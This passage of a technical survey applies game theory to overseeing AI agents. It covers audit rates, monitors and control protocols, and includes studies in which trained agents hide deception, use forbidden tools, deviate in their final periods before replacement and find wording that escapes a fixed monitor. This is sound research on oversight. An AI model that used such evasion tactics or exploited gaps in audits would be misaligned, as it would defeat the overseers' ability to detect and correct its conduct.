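Agarwal and colleagues respond to the lack of a stable equilibrium by adjusting the rewards as the two models learn. Ideally, the solver would always give aligned answers and the auditor would never need to check. This is not an equilibrium, because the solver would begin to exploit the lack of checks. But models change gradually during training, so a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards might hold them near the ideal.

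The experiments tested this on programming problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct as both solver and auditor. The solver writes a Python program or abstains. The auditor sees the program and either abstains or writes one test that it expects the program to fail. The benchmark's own tests determine whether the program is correct.

The designer assigns each outcome a value, separate from the rewards the models receive. A correct program that the auditor leaves alone is worth 1, a caught error 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false accusation −0.3 and an undetected error −1. After each round of training, the controller estimates the average value on fresh problems and uses Thompson sampling to pick one of eight sets of rewards for the next round. It draws a random score for each set around that set's average result so far, with a wider spread for sets it has tried less often, and picks the set with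 the highest score.

Training ran for 80 rounds. The comparison runs used a fixed reward for correctness, a fixed default set of rewards, or a solver trained alone with the same number of training steps. The table gives the share of all samples in which the solver submitted an incorrect program, which Agarwal and colleagues call the hallucination rate.

| Training method | Held-out problems | LiveCodeBench |
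|---|---|---|
| Adaptive rewards | 28.6% | 56.75% |
| Fixed reward for correctness | 60.8% | 84.0% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% | – |
| Solver alone | 62.2% | – |

On the held-out problems, the adaptive method reduced the rate by 52% compared with the best comparison run. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate coding benchmark, it reduced the rate by 32% compared with the fixed reward for correctness.

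Part of this improvement came from abstaining. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptive solver was the most reliable when it submitted a program, but it solved fewer problems overall than the solver with the fixed correctness reward. It abstained so often that its average value to the designer fell below that of the untrained model. Still, it did not always abstain, as a solver did when the researchers trained it alone and rewarded it for abstaining.

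Each method had only one training run, so luck could explain some of the difference. The default rewards performed badly when held fixed, yet the controller's final estimates placed them among the best of the eight sets. This suggests that a reward's effect depends on what the models have already learned, which is a reason to adjust rewards rather than search for one ideal set. The experiment does not test the equilibrium formulas, because nobody knows Ω for a real model and the solver had a third option, abstaining.

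### An agent with access to lose

A one-shot game needs a fine to deter misconduct. In a game with states, the overseer can instead cut off the agent's future earnings. Suppose an agent earns 1 in each period while it has access to a company's systems. It can gain 3 once by breaking the rules, but it loses access permanently if an audit catches it. The two states are access and no access, and the discount factor is 0.9.

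An agent that keeps its access can expect 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 from later periods. If the audit probability is p, the agent gains 3 by deviating and loses 9p on average, so it complies if p is at least 1/3. No fine is needed, because losing access is equivalent to a penalty of 9. The solver–auditor formula gives the same answer with Ω = 3 and r_A − r_M = 9. The threshold is also the same if the agent can deviate in every period.

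Deterrence now depends on how much the agent values its future access. With a discount factor of 0.99, later periods are worth 99, and an audit rate of about 3% is enough to deter misconduct. With a discount factor of 0.5, they are worth 1, and the agent deviates even if an audit is certain. The threat of losing access would not deter an agent trained only on immediate payoffs, like the language models in the tool-use experiment.

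A known end date also weakens deterrence. Suppose the agent can deviate in any period and the company audits 40% of periods, which is more than enough to deter an agent that expects to work indefinitely. If the agent knows when a newer model will replace it, it deviates in the last period because it has no future work to lose. Working backwards from there shows that it deviates in each of the last six periods and complies in all earlier ones.

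The threshold of 1/3 accounts only for the agent's incentives. If the agent always complies, audits catch nothing, so an overseer who pays for them would prefer to stop auditing.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a game with a richer state, which records how many periods, inspections and intended violations remain. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation. Suppose there are three periods, one inspection and one intended violation, which gains the agent 1 if it succeeds and costs it 1 if the inspector catches it. The inspector uses the inspection in the first period with probability 1/4. If it is still unused in the second period, the inspector uses it then with probability 1/3, and otherwise saves it for the third. Under this schedule the agent expects ½ whether it violates at once or waits.

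The agent in this game can see when an inspection takes place, so once the inspector has used its only inspection, the agent can violate freely in any remaining period. An overseer with a limited number of audits would therefore do better to hide how many are left.

### Binding the overseer to an audit rule

The paradox of penalties arises because the overseer decides whether to check based on its incentives at the time. A designer can remove that choice. Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a judge every answer the auditor flags and a random fraction ρ of the rest. If the judge makes no mistakes and the auditor never flags anything, the solver does best to give aligned answers when ρ(r_A − r_M) is greater than Ω. With ρ = 0.1 and Ω = 0.5, the gap between the two rewards must exceed 5, so r_M = −1 is too mild and r_M = −5 is sufficient. The heavier penalty changes the solver's conduct here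 because the review rate does not fall in response.

Commitment also helps in von Stengel's game. If the inspector can commit to the same random schedule described above, the agent acts legally as long as the inspection remains unused. In the three-period example, the agent then never violates in the half of cases where the inspector saves the inspection for the last period. Commitment raises the inspector's payoff when even a caught violation is worse for both players than legal conduct.

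*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a one-shot game with many agents, such as applicants for a benefit who may misreport their circumstances. The overseer announces and commits to an audit probability for each possible report, and the agents then choose what to report. If several equilibria are possible, the overseer assumes the agents will play the one that is worst for it.

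In one example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An audit costs the overseer 1, and an applicant who falsely claims the higher payment loses 4 if audited. A false claim is worth 2 − 4p to an applicant entitled to 1, where p is the probability that a high claim is audited, so these applicants tell the truth if p is above ¼. Just above that rate, the overseer's average payoff is about 1.875 per applicant. Just below it, everyone claims the higher payment and the overseer gets about 0.25. At exactly ¼, applicants entitled to 1 are indifferent and might all lie, so no single rate is best. The overseer could always do slightly better by moving closer to ¼ from above. In practice, the overseer should audit slightly more than a quarter of high claims.

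An overseer that could not commit would do worse in this example. If nobody lied, it would save money by cancelling the audits. In equilibrium, a third of the applicants entitled to 1 would lie, just enough to make auditing worthwhile, and the overseer's payoff would fall to about 1.33.

Das and colleagues prove that a heavier penalty never hurts an overseer who can commit, because the overseer can reduce the audit rate in proportion and leave the applicants' incentives unchanged. Doubling the penalty to 8 would halve the necessary audit rate to just above ⅛, and everyone would still tell the truth. In this model a heavier penalty would help even without commitment, because the overseer keeps the fines. With a penalty of 8, the share of low applicants who lie would fall from a third to a seventh. The paradox of penalties therefore also requires that the penalty hurt the agent without rewarding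 the auditor.

The overseer also needs enough resources to carry out the audits it promises. If the budget in this example covers audits for at most a quarter of all applicants, no audit strategy can rule out an equilibrium in which everyone claims the higher payment.

### When commitment works too well

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that pays an AI provider for each task but cannot see which model the provider uses, so the provider can save money by secretly using a cheaper one. In this one-shot game, the company first sees a rough signal of quality, such as the length of an answer, and then decides whether to pay for a closer inspection. It can reward good results but cannot fine the provider.

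Suppose the good model costs the provider 1 and produces work worth 2 to the company, while the bad model costs nothing and produces nothing of value. The rough signal is uninformative, but an inspection, which costs 1, reveals which model the provider used. If the company always inspects and pays 1 for good work, it spends the full 2 it gains. But if it commits to inspecting 1% of the time and paying 100 whenever an inspection finds good work, the provider still expects a payment of 1, and the expected cost of inspection falls to 0.01. The company keeps 0.99. It could do better by inspecting 0.1% of the time and paying 1,000, and so on, so no contract is optimal.

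Such contracts are unrealistic because few companies could promise the payments and few providers would accept the risk. Saig and colleagues prove that an optimal contract exists again if the company cannot commit to inspection probabilities, or if the payment after an inspection can never exceed the payment without one. In the example, the second restriction removes all the benefit of random inspection. The company would have to pay 1/p for uninspected work, where p is the inspection probability, to make the good model worthwhile. It would do best to inspect every time, which would leave it with nothing. In other cases random inspection still saves money under either restriction.

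They also calculated contracts from benchmark data. On AlpacaEval, a set of questions with human judgements of answer quality, the company inspects only short answers. It pays $0.47 for a short answer that beats a reference answer from GPT-4, and $0.03 for any long answer. This contract gives the provider reason to use GPT-4o, the most expensive of three models. The company gains about $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that does not adapt to the first signal. No real providers took part, and the result assumes that a winning answer is worth $2 to the company and that providers respond exactly to their incentives.

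### Audits that make mistakes

So far a check has always revealed the truth. Agarwal and colleagues extend their game to a judge who condemns a misaligned answer with probability κ_tp and an aligned one with probability κ_fp. The solver may also do the opposite of what it intends, with probability ε. The audit rate at which the solver is indifferent becomes

p_audit = Ω / ((1 − 2ε)(κ_tp − κ_fp)(r_A − r_M)).

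In the earlier example with r_M = −1, the checking rate needed to deter the solver was 25%. If the judge is right 90% of the time on both aligned and misaligned answers and ε is 0.1, the rate rises to about 39%. If the judge condemns 60% of misaligned answers and 30% of aligned ones, the formula gives 104%, so even checking every answer would not deter the solver.

False accusations do more damage when the penalty is loss of access, because they also make honest work less valuable. Suppose each audit in the access example reaches the wrong verdict 10% of the time. An honest agent risks losing access at every audit, and the audit rate needed for deterrence doubles from 1/3 to 2/3. At that rate, access is worth 6.25 to an honest agent instead of 10, and the company wrongly removes the agent after 15 periods on average. If audits caught only 60% of deviations and still wrongly flagged 10% of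 honest work, no audit rate would deter misconduct.

*Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) shows that choosing a monitor can be harder than it seems. Its example compares two monitors, each of which gives one of two signals. The agent may be honest or deviate in one of two ways. The table gives the probability of the second signal.

| Agent's conduct | Monitor P | Monitor Q |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/2 | 1/2 |
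| First kind of deviation | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| Second kind of deviation | 1/5 | 4/15 |

Liu proves that for any number of observations, there is some decision for which Q is more useful than P, even though P separates each kind of deviation from honest conduct more sharply and ranks as more informative on a series of standard tests. In one example, the overseer makes a one-shot choice between letting the agent continue and auditing it, and honest conduct and the two deviations are all equally likely. Continuing is worth 2 if the agent is honest, auditing is worth 1 if it is not, and mistakes are worth 0. With P, the two deviations shift the signal equally in opposite directions, so one signal does not help the overseer decide, and the expected payoff is 2/3. With Q, the deviations do not cancel out, and the expected payoff is 32/45, or about 0.71.

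Liu also considers repeated monitoring. The overseer collects n signals from Q and restricts the agent's access if any of them is the second signal. If a restriction costs the agent L and the discount factor is δ, Liu's condition for deterring a deviation worth g is g ≤ δⁿdL, where d is the probability that the overseer restricts an agent that deviates. (The printed values of d, 1 − (3/5)ⁿ and 1 − (4/15)ⁿ, apply to the first signal, not the second.)

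The condition leaves out the restrictions that fall on honest agents. With three signals, the rule restricts an honest agent 87.5% of the time, an agent that deviates in the first way 93.6% of the time, and one that deviates in the second way only 60.6% of the time. An honest agent could therefore lower its risk by deviating in the second way. The correct condition is

g ≤ δⁿ(d − f)L,

where f is the probability of restricting an honest agent. Reacting to the first signal instead would deter the second kind of deviation but encourage the first.

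A better rule would restrict the agent when the second signal appears unusually often or unusually rarely. With 100 signals, a rule that allows between 40 and 55 appearances restricts about 15% of honest agents and at least 82% of deviating ones. If δ is 0.99, this rule deters deviations that gain the agent up to about a quarter of L. If δ is 0.9, it deters almost nothing, because the agent gives too little weight to a restriction that comes so late. The overseer therefore has to balance the accuracy gained from a longer record against the delay it causes.

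### A monitor that reads the whole record

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that works through a task with a changing state. The agent's reward depends only on what a human evaluator sees, such as the final answer. After the task, a monitor reads the full record and either describes a deception or reports that it found none. A fixed verifier then scores the monitor's claim: c for a correct accusation, 0 for a correct report of no deception, and −c for any other claim. The monitor receives this score, and the agent loses λ times the score.

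Backward induction, which means working backwards from the last decision, solves this game. The monitor moves last and has seen everything, so with an accurate verifier it always does best to tell the truth. The agent can predict this, so it avoids deception if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from deceiving. Neither player has to randomise, unlike in the inspection game, where an overseer who finds nothing has wasted the cost of looking. Here, the monitor can read the record at no cost and loses c if it misses a deception. The model therefore suits an automated monitor better than an employee with little time.

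The solution can still work if the verifier makes some errors. Suppose the expected score of any claim is within ε of the correct score. After an honest run, a report of no deception scores at least −ε, and a false accusation scores at most −c + ε, so the monitor expects a higher score for telling the truth if ε is below c/2. The difference between true and false claims is larger after a deceptive run, so the limit on ε comes from honest runs. The agent's expected penalty must also remain large enough to deter deception despite these errors.

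Li and colleagues trained agents and monitors together, with the monitor learning faster so it could keep up with the agent. The agents were three small language models, and the verifier was Qwen3-8B. In a role-playing task, agents had misaligned goals or past mistakes to hide. In a question-answering task and a simulated online shop, agents could use forbidden tools to succeed more easily. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised use of the forbidden tool to almost 100% in the question-answering task.

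| Agent model | Deception in role-play: best alternative / trained monitor | Shop success without forbidden tools: best alternative / trained monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 60.4% / 6.3% | 17.2% / 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.4% / 9.4% | 15.6% / 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.1% / 7.2% | 80.5% / 85.9% |

On average across the three models, the trained monitor lowered deception in role-play by 26 percentage points compared with the best alternative. It raised honest success by 15.3 points in question answering and 39.8 points in the shop, where most of the gain came from the two smaller models. For Qwen3-8B, a fixed monitor, which did not learn during training, did almost as well in the shop but left deception at 96.6% in role-play. Agents facing a fixed monitor became more honest at first, then found wording that escaped detection, and training reinforced that wording.

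The evidence that the verifier was accurate enough is weaker than it looks. The theorem's limit on error applies to every possible record and claim, but Li and colleagues estimated ε from the verifier's average error rates, which gave 0.18c for Qwen3-8B. An average can be low even if the verifier consistently misjudges one type of deception, and an agent trained against the verifier would have a reason to find that type.

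They also paired the Qwen3-8B agent with a weaker monitor, Qwen2.5-3B, which took longer to learn but achieved similar results, with 5.6% deception in role-play. This is encouraging for overseers less capable than the agents they check. But the weaker monitor still needed a verifier as capable as the agent, another Qwen3-8B, to check its accusations.

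## Worst-case analysis: treating the agent as an opponent

The audit rates in an auditing game depend on how much the agent gains from misconduct, which nobody knows for a trained model. An analyst can do without this number by assuming that the agent's payoff is the overseer's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. Whatever policy the overseer chooses, no agent can do more harm than one that maximises harm. A limit on harm that holds against this opponent therefore also holds for a careless, confused or well-meaning agent, as long as the game includes every action the agent might take.

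### Shapley's recursion

Shapley's 1953 method for zero-sum games calculates this limit by looking one more step ahead in each round. Raghavan, in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, writes it in a form equivalent to

vₙ(s) = val[ r(s, a, o) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, o) vₙ₋₁(s′) ],

where r is the harm done at this step and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The expression in brackets gives one number for each joint action, so it describes a one-step game. The operator val gives the smallest expected harm that the overseer can guarantee in that game, choosing at random if necessary. The calculation starts with v₀ = 0. Each round shrinks the remaining error at least by the factor γ, so the results approach a single solution.

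Take a system that keeps working until the overseer catches the agent deviating, with γ = 0.5 and the following harm at each step.

| | Overseer: ignore | Overseer: watch |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent: comply** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent: deviate** | 4 | 1, and the game ends |

Watching counts as 1 unit of harm. An unwatched deviation does 4 units of harm, and a watched one does none but leads to shutdown. If v is the harm expected from the next step onwards, the entries are v/2 and 1 + v/2 in the top row and 4 + v/2 and 1 in the bottom row.

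In the first round v is 0, and an overseer who watches gets a total of 1 whatever the agent does, so v₁ = 1. In the second round, the entries for an agent that complies are 0.5 if the overseer doesn't watch and 1.5 if it does. For an agent that deviates, they are 4.5 and 1. The overseer now does best to randomise. If it watches with probability y, the expected harm is 0.5 + y when the agent complies and 4.5 − 3.5y when it deviates. These are equal at y = 8/9, which gives v₂ = 1.389. The next two rounds give v₃ = 1.547 and v₄ = 1.611.

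At the limit, updating v leaves it unchanged. The equation for complying is then v = v/2 + y, so y = v/2. Setting the harm from deviating equal to the harm from complying gives y(4 + v/2) = 4. Substituting y = v/2 gives v² + 8v − 16 = 0, whose positive root is v = √32 − 4, or about 1.657. The overseer watches with probability v/2, about 0.83, and the harm-maximising agent deviates with probability v/8, about 0.21.

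An overseer who follows this policy can expect a total harm of 1.657 whether the agent always complies, always deviates or mixes the two in any way. An overseer who always watches can guarantee only that the expected total is at most 2, and one who always ignores the agent can guarantee only that it is at most 8. The overseer can sometimes ignore the agent because a caught deviation leads to shutdown. If the game continued after a caught deviation, the agent would lose nothing by getting caught, and the overseer would have to watch at every step, for a total harm of 2.

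Shapley's rounds approach 1.657 from below, so an analyst who stops early will underestimate the harm the agent can do. Raghavan also describes a variant by Hoffman and Karp that avoids this. Each round finds the overseer's best policy for the current one-step game, then solves the MDP the agent faces under that policy. Here the rounds give 2, 1.778, 1.7 and 1.672, each of which is the most harm the agent can do against that round's overseer policy.

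The exact answer is irrational, although every number in the game is rational. This cannot happen in zero-sum games that are turn-based or in which only one player's actions affect the next state.

### From payoffs to safety

A discounted total lets the overseer trade an occasional accident for less watching. Where no accident is acceptable, the analyst can use a safety objective instead, and ask for the greatest probability of never entering an unsafe state. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, define it as

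V(s) = sup inf Pr(the game never leaves the safe states, starting from s).

The infimum is over the agent's policies and the supremum over the overseer's, so V(s) is the highest probability of safety that the overseer can guarantee, or at least approach. The agent's best probability of reaching an unsafe state is 1 − V(s).

The simplest case is a turn-based game without chance, where the overseer either can or cannot guarantee safety. *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers* (Neider and Markgraf, 2019) defines a winning set as a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe ones, where the overseer always has a move that stays in the set and the agent has no move that leaves it. The overseer can then guarantee safety forever by always choosing a move that stays in the set.

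Suppose an agent manages files and the only unsafe state is "files lost".

| State | Who moves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choice of access | overseer | 2 or 3 |
| 2. Limited access | agent | 1 |
| 3. Full access | agent | 1 or 4 |
| 4. Backup missing | overseer | 5 |
| 5. Work without a backup | agent | 4 or files lost |

One can find a winning set by starting with all five safe states and repeatedly removing any from which the overseer cannot keep the game inside the remaining set. State 5 drops out first, because the agent can lose the files there. State 4 drops out next, because the overseer's only move leads to 5, and then state 3, because the agent can move to 4. States 1 and 2 remain, so the overseer should always grant limited access. Full access is dangerous even though the loss comes several moves later. If the overseer could restore the backup in state 4 and return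 to state 1, only state 5 would drop out, and full access would be safe.

On a finite graph this takes time proportional to the size of the graph. With infinitely many states the striking out may never finish, but one can still check a proposed winning set against the definition. Neider and Markgraf therefore use a learning program to propose winning sets, and a second program checks each one and returns a counterexample if it fails.

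In one example, a robot moves one unit left or right along a line and must never go below 0. The system controls it between 0 and 1, between 2 and 3, and so on, while an opponent controls it in the other intervals. The robot starts between 0 and 1. The interval from 0 to 3 is a winning set because the system can always move the robot into the middle third, and from there the opponent can only move it to one of the outer two.

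When the game involves chance, the overseer can compute pₙ(s), the highest probability of staying safe for n more steps that it can guarantee from state s. p₀ is 1 in safe states and 0 in unsafe ones. For each later n, pₙ(s) is the value of a one-step game whose entries are the averages of pₙ₋₁ over the next states. This is Shapley's recursion without the harm at each step or the discount. The guarantee depends heavily on the number of steps. If even the best policy leaves a risk of 1 in 1,000 at every step, the system has a 55% chance of staying safe for 600 steps and no chance of staying safe forever.

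Without a discount, it is also harder to know when to stop calculating. Programs usually start with a probability of 0 for reaching the target and stop when two successive rounds give nearly the same answer. Suppose the target is the unsafe state, the risk is one in a million per step and the program stops when the change is below one in 100,000. It will stop after one round and report a risk of one in a million, although the system is certain to reach the unsafe state eventually. Grobelna and colleagues solve this problem for simultaneous games by calculating both a lower and an upper limit on the probability and stopping only when the two are close. Two earlier published attempts contained errors. The number of rounds can still grow doubly exponentially in the worst case.

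In one of their examples, a player in hiding wants to run home without being hit by an opponent who has a single snowball. If the runner leaves with a tiny probability ε in each round, a throw hits with probability at most ε, and after a miss the runner can get home safely. The thrower therefore cannot guarantee any positive probability of stopping the runner. An overseer with one inspection and no deadline is in the same position. The inspector in von Stengel's game also had one inspection, but was better off because that game lasted only three periods.

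### A supervisor for an unverified controller

*Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) applies a safety objective to a physical system run by AI. Its Safe-visor architecture combines an unverified AI controller with a supervisor and a safety advisor. The supervisor accepts or rejects each of the controller's commands, and the safety advisor replaces those it rejects. Unlike the overseer in the Oversight Game, the supervisor checks every command without waiting for a request.

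The opponent in this game is an outside party that affects the same system, such as a vehicle that a drone has to follow. The AI controller is on the supervisor's side, but the guarantee doesn't depend on how the controller behaves, because the supervisor can reject anything it proposes.

The designers prepare the advisor in advance. They divide the continuous range of positions and speeds into a finite grid and calculate the lowest achievable probability of a violation, working backwards from the end of the task. Leaving out the corrections for the grid's inaccuracy, the recursion is

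Vₙ₊₁(x) = minᵤ max_w Σ T(x′ | x, u, w) Vₙ(x′),

where u is the advisor's command, w is the opponent's action, T gives the transition probabilities and V is 1 once a violation has happened. Because the maximum comes inside the minimum, the opponent in effect sees the command before it acts. Zhong and colleagues note that a real opponent need not be this rational, and that they favour it so that the guarantee covers whatever it does.

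While the system runs, the supervisor first checks that the grid will still track the real system if it accepts the command. It then estimates the probability of a violation as 1 − C₁C₂. C₁ is a lower bound on the probability of having stayed safe so far, and C₂ is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe from then on if the supervisor accepts this command and the advisor takes over afterwards. The supervisor accepts the command if the estimate is no more than a limit η that the designer sets. With η = 0.01 and C₁ = 0.996, it accepts only commands that leave a future risk below about 0.6%, because earlier risks count toward the limit. The theorem is that if the advisor alone could meet the limit, the probability of a violation during the whole task is at most η for any strategy of the opponent.

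In the case study, a four-rotor drone had to stay within half a metre of a moving ground vehicle on each of two axes for a minute, or 600 steps, with η = 0.01 for each axis. In the first 100,000 simulations, the drone's controller issued random commands. The drone stayed within its limits in every run with the Safe-visor and in none without it. The supervisor accepted about 70% of the random commands. The simulated vehicle also moved at random, because its worst possible strategy was too hard to calculate. The simulations therefore did not test the guarantee against that strategy.

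The next experiment used a real drone and a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The controller performed worse than in simulation because its training model did not match the real system, and without the Safe-visor it let the drone leave the permitted area. The Safe-visor kept the drone within its limits, but accepted only 2.5% of the controller's commands on one axis and 8% on the other. Because the fallback advisor did nearly all the flying, the experiment shows that the fallback was safe but gives little evidence of how much useful work an AI controller can do under supervision.

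### Programs that check stochastic games

Engineers can use existing software to solve these recursions. PRISM-games, an extension of the model checker PRISM, takes a description of a game and computes requested quantities, such as the greatest probability of safety that one player can guarantee. *PRISM-games 3.0* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) describes the version that added simultaneous moves, equilibria and real-time models. Storm, another model checker, also has solvers for stochastic games.

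An exact answer can mislead if the probabilities in the model are guesses. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games to models that give a range for each transition probability. It adds an adversarial player called nature, which picks the worst values within those ranges. In the watch-and-deviate game, suppose a watching overseer catches between 80% and 99% of deviations, and a missed deviation does its usual harm of 4 and lets the game continue. Nature picks 80%, which raises the limit on harm from 1.657 to 2, and the overseer has to watch at every step to keep harm within that limit.

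Assuming opposed payoffs also makes the games easier to solve. On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, He and Parker solved zero-sum games of this kind with more than 2 million states within two hours. When the players had separate payoffs, the largest games they solved in that time had about 0.4 million states.

With language-model agents, researchers have mostly used looser versions of these ideas. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) treats the design of a team of agents as a Stackelberg game in which a designer moves first and an adversary then compromises some of the agents. Language models play both roles, and the designer revises the team after seeing the strongest attack the adversary has found. In tests, the resulting teams withstood the attacks and performed about as well as teams designed only for the task. But the adversary's search can miss the worst attack, so the method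 doesn't give a limit like Shapley's. Griffin and colleagues (2024) modelled red-team exercises as partially observable stochastic games.

Other systems do not model a second player. *ProbGuard* (2025) models an agent and its environment as one random process and predicts its future states, which works only while the agent behaves as it has before. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) is closer to a winning set, because it aims to put a barrier outside the language model that keeps the agent from reaching unsafe states. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that no system yet gives formal safety guarantees for an agent's plans over a whole task.

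### A guarantee about the average

An overseer can also get a guarantee without a model of the transitions. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose Calibrated Collective Oversight, which limits the average rate of bad outcomes. In this method only one player chooses. At each step an agent offers several actions and gives each a utility U(s, a). One of them is a baseline a₀, such as doing nothing, which the method assumes is always safe. Several weaker overseers score every action, and the penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of the baseline:

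Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

The system carries out the action with the highest U − λΔ, where λ sets the level of caution. It then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where α is the target loss rate and η is a step size (not the Safe-visor's risk limit). Caution rises after a bad outcome and slowly falls after good ones.

The proof adds up these changes. After t + 1 steps, λ has moved by η times the difference between the total loss and (t + 1)α. But λ cannot rise forever. Above some level λ̄ the system always picks the baseline, which causes no loss, so λ falls again and can never exceed λ̄ + η. Starting from λ₀, the average loss is therefore at most

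α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1).

If λ̄ is 0.8, λ₀ is 0, η is 0.1 and the target is 5%, the limit is 14% after 100 steps and 5.9% after 1,000. The limit holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary chooses, provided the overseers score every non-baseline action differently from the baseline. If a harmful action gets the same scores as the baseline, its penalty is zero and no amount of caution will exclude it.

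Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each bug, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. In about half of the cases, the most thorough patch came from an agent told to include a security flaw. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing only a few files from the project.

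| Selection rule | Flawed patches chosen | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline (least effort) | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but the benefit was small. With a target of 5%, it fixed seven more bugs than the baseline and let through 15 flawed patches. The trade-off was better in a text-based adventure game with ethical choices, where a target of 15% reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% of steps with no loss of reward.

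The Safe-visor limits the probability that even one violation happens, while this method lets violations continue at a chosen rate. This method may suit minor faults in a long series of tasks, but Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is a poor fit for rare catastrophes, because the system becomes more cautious only after a loss.

### What worst-case analysis costs

An overseer following a worst-case policy is cautious even when the agent is harmless. In the watch-and-deviate game, this overseer loses 1.657 when the agent always complies, all of it from watching. An overseer that knew the agent deviated at 1% of steps could ignore it and expect a total harm of only 0.08. Ignoring the agent is better whenever it deviates at random less than about 21% of the time. So the worst-case policy is worth using only if the overseer has little evidence about the agent or cannot trust the evidence it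 has.

Cautious oversight can also block an agent's work without making the agent safe. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of agents handling transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. They call this the "verifier tax", though the finding comes from one study. Checking single actions is weaker than keeping the agent within a winning set, which would also exclude states from which an unsafe route is available.

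However, calculating a winning set for a real computer system is usually infeasible. Most techniques of this kind need the whole system in memory, according to Storm's developers. If each file on a shared drive can be intact, archived or deleted, 13 files give about 1.6 million states, close to the size of the largest games that He and Parker solved, and 30 files give about 200 trillion. Recording only how many files are in each condition reduces the 200 trillion to 496, but the model can then no longer distinguish files that somebody needs from files that nobody needs. The Safe-visor's designers kept their grid small by treating the drone's two axes as separate games with about 2,000 cells each, whereas a joint grid would have had 4 million.

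Finally, the limit covers only the actions in the model. The drone's guarantee assumes that the vehicle never accelerates at more than 0.6 metres per second squared, which is easy to check. Listing everything a coding agent can do on a company's servers is much harder, and one omission can invalidate the guarantee. In the file example, the overseer was safe as long as it granted only limited access. But suppose the agent can turn limited access into full access, and the analyst left that move out. With the move included, the calculation removes state 2 and then state 1, leaving no winning set.

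## How far the models fit real overseers and agents

A worst-case guarantee fails if the analyst left out an action the agent can take. The other models depend on further facts, such as how carefully people review requests and how often agents make mistakes. Researchers and companies measured some of these in 2025 and 2026, mostly among software developers who use coding agents.

### How people supervise agents

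In the Oversight Game, the overseer can change an action only after the agent asks, but real users also step in unasked. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people new to Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. *SWE-chat* (2026), which uses data that don't come from a vendor, puts the rate at 3.5% to 5.2% and finds that users push back against the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. The most common reason in Anthropic's data, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

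Experienced users also approve fewer actions one by one. New users use full automatic approval in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. In the game's terms, these users trust every action but keep a partial override.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The company also paid 1,053 professional testers to join a coding study where one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

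Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated checker the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not harm their own projects. The developer Simon Willison agreed that the checker was better than constant approvals but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands.

Other evidence also suggests that people approve actions carelessly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than the others, so knowing about the risks does not seem to be enough to make people review closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with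 agents and files, and ineffective user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the approval prompt did not reveal what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine whatever the script contains.

In the model's terms, a person who clicks "approve" without reading has chosen trust, even if the log records a review. A detection rate of 13.5% could mean that overseers examine every prompt and notice 13.5% of the dangers, or that they examine 15% of prompts and notice 90% of the dangers in those. The agent's incentive to ask is the same in both cases because it depends only on the product of the two rates. But the overseer needs clearer prompts in the first case, and fewer prompts or a stronger reason to read them in the second.

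### Adding workload to the state

Most of the games fix the overseer's skill and attention in advance. Overman and Bayati's experiment used a language model in place of the human, and it could not get tired either. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because repeated approvals wear down people's attention within a session and, over a longer period, people lose the skills they need to judge the agent's work through lack of practice. Much of their evidence comes from earlier research on automation and from studies of chatbots, so it does not give a rate of decline for people who review agents.

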